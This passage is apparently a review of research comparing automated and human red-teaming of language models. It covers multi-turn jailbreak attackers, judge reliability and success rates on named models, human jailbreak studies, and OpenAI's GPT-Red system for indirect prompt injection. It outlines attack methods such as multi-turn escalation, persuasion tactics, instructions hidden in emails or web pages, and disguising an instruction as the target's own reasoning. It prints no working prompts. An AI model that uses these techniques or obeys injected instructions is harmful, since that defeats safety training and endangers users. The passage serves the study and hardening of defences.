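A judge that reads more replies also has more chances to make a mistake. GOAT's ASR@10 counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of the 50 replies in ten five-turn conversations. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, with each error independent, it would record a false success on about 40% of requests that never produced anything harmful. Real mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a judge's accuracy on single replies can still make ASR@10 look more reliable than it is.

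Judges can also disagree about how much harmful detail a reply needs to count as a success. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this with a multi-turn attacker that moves through five phases, from learning about the target to asking for the harmful material. The attacker tried one request from each of seven categories on six target models, for a total of 42 attacks. Three models from different families debated each reply and voted on a checklist. The lenient rule required a reply to pass only one critical item. The strict rule required a complete answer with real values and concrete steps that a reader could follow.

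Between 97.6% and 100% of the attacks succeeded under the lenient rule, compared with 66.7% to 78.6% under the strict rule (71.4% on average). The test is small. The attacker also received the evaluator's scores and checklist feedback during the conversation, so using several judges doesn't remove the problem of guiding and scoring the attacks with the same signal.

### A success rate pooled over 36 pairs

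*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reported an overall success rate of 97.14% with a much simpler set-up. It used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden notes before answering. Each attacker received written instructions, including some persuasion techniques, and then talked to the target for ten turns without a separate planner, optimizer or judge.

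The researchers tested nine target models on 70 harmful requests. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each reply from 0 to 5. Gemini and Grok were also targets, so they judged some of their own replies. Only a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success, which is a stricter standard than most of the others here. The judges' agreement was moderate by one measure (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and good by another that counts near misses as partial agreement.

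The 97.14% success rate means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply that scored 5. It isn't the chance that a given attacker will succeed against a given target. If each pair had an independent 10% chance on every request, this rate would still be about 98%. The share of individual replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for requests about cybercrime.

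The results for individual targets are more informative, although they still pool the four attackers:

| Target | Requests with a maximum harm score from at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The attackers varied just as widely. With results pooled over the nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target or slipped out of its attacker role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An attacker's failures can therefore make a target look safer than it is.

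Hagendorff and colleagues also put the 70 requests to the targets directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave maximum-score replies most often, on 4.28% of requests. The conversations clearly made a large difference, but the control used one message per request, whereas the main experiment used up to 40 across the four attackers. A control with 40 rewordings of each request would show how much of the gain came from conversation rather than repetition.

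### Results on newer models

The four original papers tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Zhang and colleagues report more recent results on 21 targets, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. They added an attack called CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying. Every attack had five turns, 20 exchanges and no fresh starts, and a single GPT-4o judge scored the replies. The table shows nine of these targets.

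| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.4% | 58.5% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52.2% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

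CrescendoX had the highest success rate on 19 of the 21 targets, all except the two Claude models. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a CrescendoX rate of 84.3%, close to those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores for models available only through a company's service may also reflect filters around the model.

X-Teaming succeeded on 96.2% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these figures can't show how much the model improved because the attack budgets differed. The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 50 plans and up to 500 turns, while the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed one plan and 20 exchanges. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it was tested with the same small budget. X-Teaming succeeded on 81.8% of requests against it, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much harder to break than GPT-4o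 under these conditions.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with an attacker model trained for the task. The attacker pursued five requests against each model, each in a separate conversation of up to ten turns. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first turn, so most of its successes didn't depend on a long conversation. The attacker refused to write a message three times, always against Gemini, so Gemini had fewer attacks to resist.

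Claude Opus 4.6 failed on two requests and the others on one each, but these numbers are too small to rank the models. With two successes in five attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 12% to 77%.

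## How do automated attackers compare with human red teamers?

A fair comparison would give people and automated attackers the same requests and targets, similar time or money, and the same judge. Few published studies come close. Pavlova and colleagues designed GOAT to change technique as a human tester would, but their evidence that it does so is example conversations, with no human control group. Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, and OpenAI have both published direct comparisons, but in each, the human and automated attackers also differed in other ways.

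### People in a conversation, machines with one message

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced testers to break four defenses applied to Llama 3 8B. The testers worked through 240 HarmBench requests in a chat window, with no access to the model's internals. The first tester had 30 minutes for each request. If that attempt succeeded only partly, a second tester started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried. GPT-4o made the final check.

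For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, on three of the defenses. RR alters the model's internal representations to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to withstand attacks on those representations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a reply. In the "combined" row, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

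| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% |

On three defenses, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. On the fourth, a closed model called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET. They cite a 0% success rate from its developers' paper, but warn against comparing that directly with the human result.

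However, all six automated attacks used a single message, while the human testers could hold a conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code was not yet public. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of using human testers from the effect of allowing a conversation.

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Single-message attacks succeeded on only about 6% of all requests across the four defenses, below even the 8.3% that the combined attacks achieved on RR. The testers had no reason to stop at one message, so the 6% understates what they could have done with one, but it still suggests that much of their lead came from having a conversation. Restricting people to a single message, which Li and colleagues propose as future work, or running Crescendo on the same defenses would help separate the effect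 of multiple turns from the effect of having a human attacker.

Other differences complicate the comparison. Two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the human testers couldn't see. The testers had a time limit, while the automated attacks had limits on steps or computation. Li and colleagues say the human testers were also "orders of magnitude" more expensive. They say their results don't show that human red teaming is superior.

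The study gives better evidence that automated scores poorly predict how well a defense will hold up against people. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against the combined automated attacks, which succeeded on 8.3% and 10.0% of requests, but people broke RR on 51.7% of requests and LAT on 75.4%.

Human testers did less well when the subject required specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues separately asked testers to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions from a model that had undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the team removed it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 questions, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defenses.

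Li and colleagues released the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. Each conversation is labeled with its main tactic and includes the tester's notes. The dataset leaves out the models' replies and some sensitive material. Researchers can use it to test defenses or to train automated attackers on human attacks.

### Models that hold the conversation themselves

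A second Scale AI study removed the main confound by letting the automated attackers hold conversations too. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary chat models as red teamers against GPT-4o on HarmBench's standard requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 93% and 91% of requests, although the paper's abstract and introduction differ on which model got which score. Experienced human testers succeeded on 98%.

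The models had considerable human help. An experienced tester had to prepare them so that they would write attacks, and the team wrote nine strategies based on its own experience. For each strategy, the attacker made a plan, conversed with the target and then reviewed the attempt using a verdict from GPT-4o. Failed attempts stayed in its context so that it could learn from them. After a set number of failures, the software cleared them and moved to the next strategy.

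Kritz and colleagues also tried giving the attacker all nine strategies and letting it choose, but this worked less well than going through them in order. Choosing an approach that suits the target is part of a human tester's skill, and these models seem to have lacked it. In early runs they also mislabelled replies as successes when the text looked alarming but contained nothing harmful, so the team brought in an outside judge.

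The gap of five to seven points is much smaller than the gaps in the earlier study, but GPT-4o was an easier target. People got it to comply with nearly every request, so the test couldn't measure how far ahead they might be against a harder target. GPT-4o also judged its own replies during the attacks. Against models with special defenses, such as RR, these model red teamers did worse than the best existing automated attacks, so the result on GPT-4o doesn't show that they had generally caught up with people.

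### Will people fall behind as models improve?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models become more capable. After removing the attackers' tendency to refuse, they tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests. Each pair's score was the best result from four attack methods with up to 25 tries, and the final judge was not used in the attacks.

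The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and the relationship was close to linear. Success fell gradually as the target's score rose toward the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62, then fell quickly once the target scored higher than that.

Panfilov and colleagues converted each success rate *p* to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line relating it to the gap in capability between attacker and target. A logit of 0 corresponds to a success rate of 50%, 1 to about 73% and 2 to about 88%. A straight line on this scale becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, so a change in the gap shifts the success rate most when it is near 50%, and only slightly when the attacker nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

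The forecast for people comes from placing a human attacker on this curve at an exam score of 0.898. No people took part in the attacks. That score is well above any attacker model's in the study, so the forecast assumes that the same relationship continues at higher capability.

An exam score is a crude measure of a tester's skill. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was more closely related to scores in social science subjects, such as psychology, than to scores in science and mathematics, so the overall score is an imperfect measure even for models. The forecast also holds human ability fixed, but people can learn a particular model's weaknesses over months of testing and share what they find.

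Safety training also makes a large difference when capability stays about the same. All four defenses in Li and colleagues' study started from Llama 3 8B, yet human attackers' success rate ranged from 51.7% to 87.9%. Similarly, Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. How well a future model resists human attackers could therefore depend on how hard its developers worked on safety, whatever its exam score.

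The forecast is also based mostly on single-turn attacks, since Crescendo is the only one of the four methods that uses multiple turns. The general trend is plausible, and a weak attacker will probably struggle to jailbreak a much stronger target. But the study doesn't show when human testers would stop being useful, especially in long conversations.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red has the largest reported lead of any automated attacker over people, but on a different kind of attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attacker never speaks to the agent directly, and the user may have asked for something harmless.

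GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. In each round, the software chose a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as extracting simulated private data. GPT-Red could edit one piece of material the defender would read. It drafted an attack, tested it on the defender, revised it and submitted a final version. It earned a reward if the attack was valid and achieved its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted the attack and finished the original task.

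In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did in 2022. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied, because a trick that worked on one defender often failed on another.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the system succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection and differed from those used in training. The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, while the announcement describes it as the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. These two measures can differ greatly when several people attack the same scenario.

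Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to practice. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. In training, GPT-Red could often see the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words, which a black-box attacker can't see.

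Wallace and colleagues tested the value of practice separately, using a model that had instructions but no attack training. With the same number of queries, revising one attack based on the target's replies worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with more queries. This supports using attackers that adapt. However, as with PAIR, the target had no memory of earlier drafts.

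GPT-Red's training included some multi-turn jailbreaks, in which it steered an ordinary conversation toward a harmful request, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on these and on jailbreaks in general. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that it was weak at attacks that take several exchanges. The 84% result is therefore strong evidence about planting instructions for an agent to find, but is little help in judging whether GPT-Red could beat a skilled person in conversation.

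### How developers divide the work

Automated attackers are most obviously useful for repeated testing. At 30 minutes per request, a human tester could need up to 120 hours to get through the 240 requests in Li and colleagues' study, and a developer may want to repeat the test for every new version of a model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that the company could fix them before criminals exploited them.

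The attacks can also become training data. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations for teaching models to resist multi-turn attacks. Human testing produces far fewer examples. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on small sets can learn to resist those particular attacks but remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

A controlled experiment trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a model with fixed abilities, the same kind of model allowed to test its drafts, and a model that improved through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest. The experiment measured robustness to direct prompt injections, where the attacker's message tries to override the developer's instructions, so the result doesn't cover harmful conversations.

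OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held back from training the most successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole categories of task. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

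GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the competition dataset, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But people wrote those attacks in 2025, before the model existed, and couldn't revise them when they failed. New attempts by people who could study the model would be a harder test.

Human testers also look for problems that aren't yet on any list. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o's speech feature, which testers found sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An automated attacker working through HarmBench requests wouldn't find this, because voice imitation isn't one of them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a process in which internal staff choose the first areas to test and outside experts then refine or expand them. People also supplied many of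 the ideas that automated attackers use, including GOAT's seven techniques and the nine strategies in Kritz and colleagues' study.

Automated attackers can also find new kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a way to disguise an instruction as part of the target's own reasoning, so that the target treated the instruction as a conclusion it had already reached. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers discovered it independently around the same time. OpenAI reports that the attack's success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was less than 10% on GPT-5.6.

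GPT-Red found this within a task that people had designed, with the goal and the place to attack already chosen. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also said that human testers would continue to cover GPT-Red's weak areas, including multi-turn attacks.
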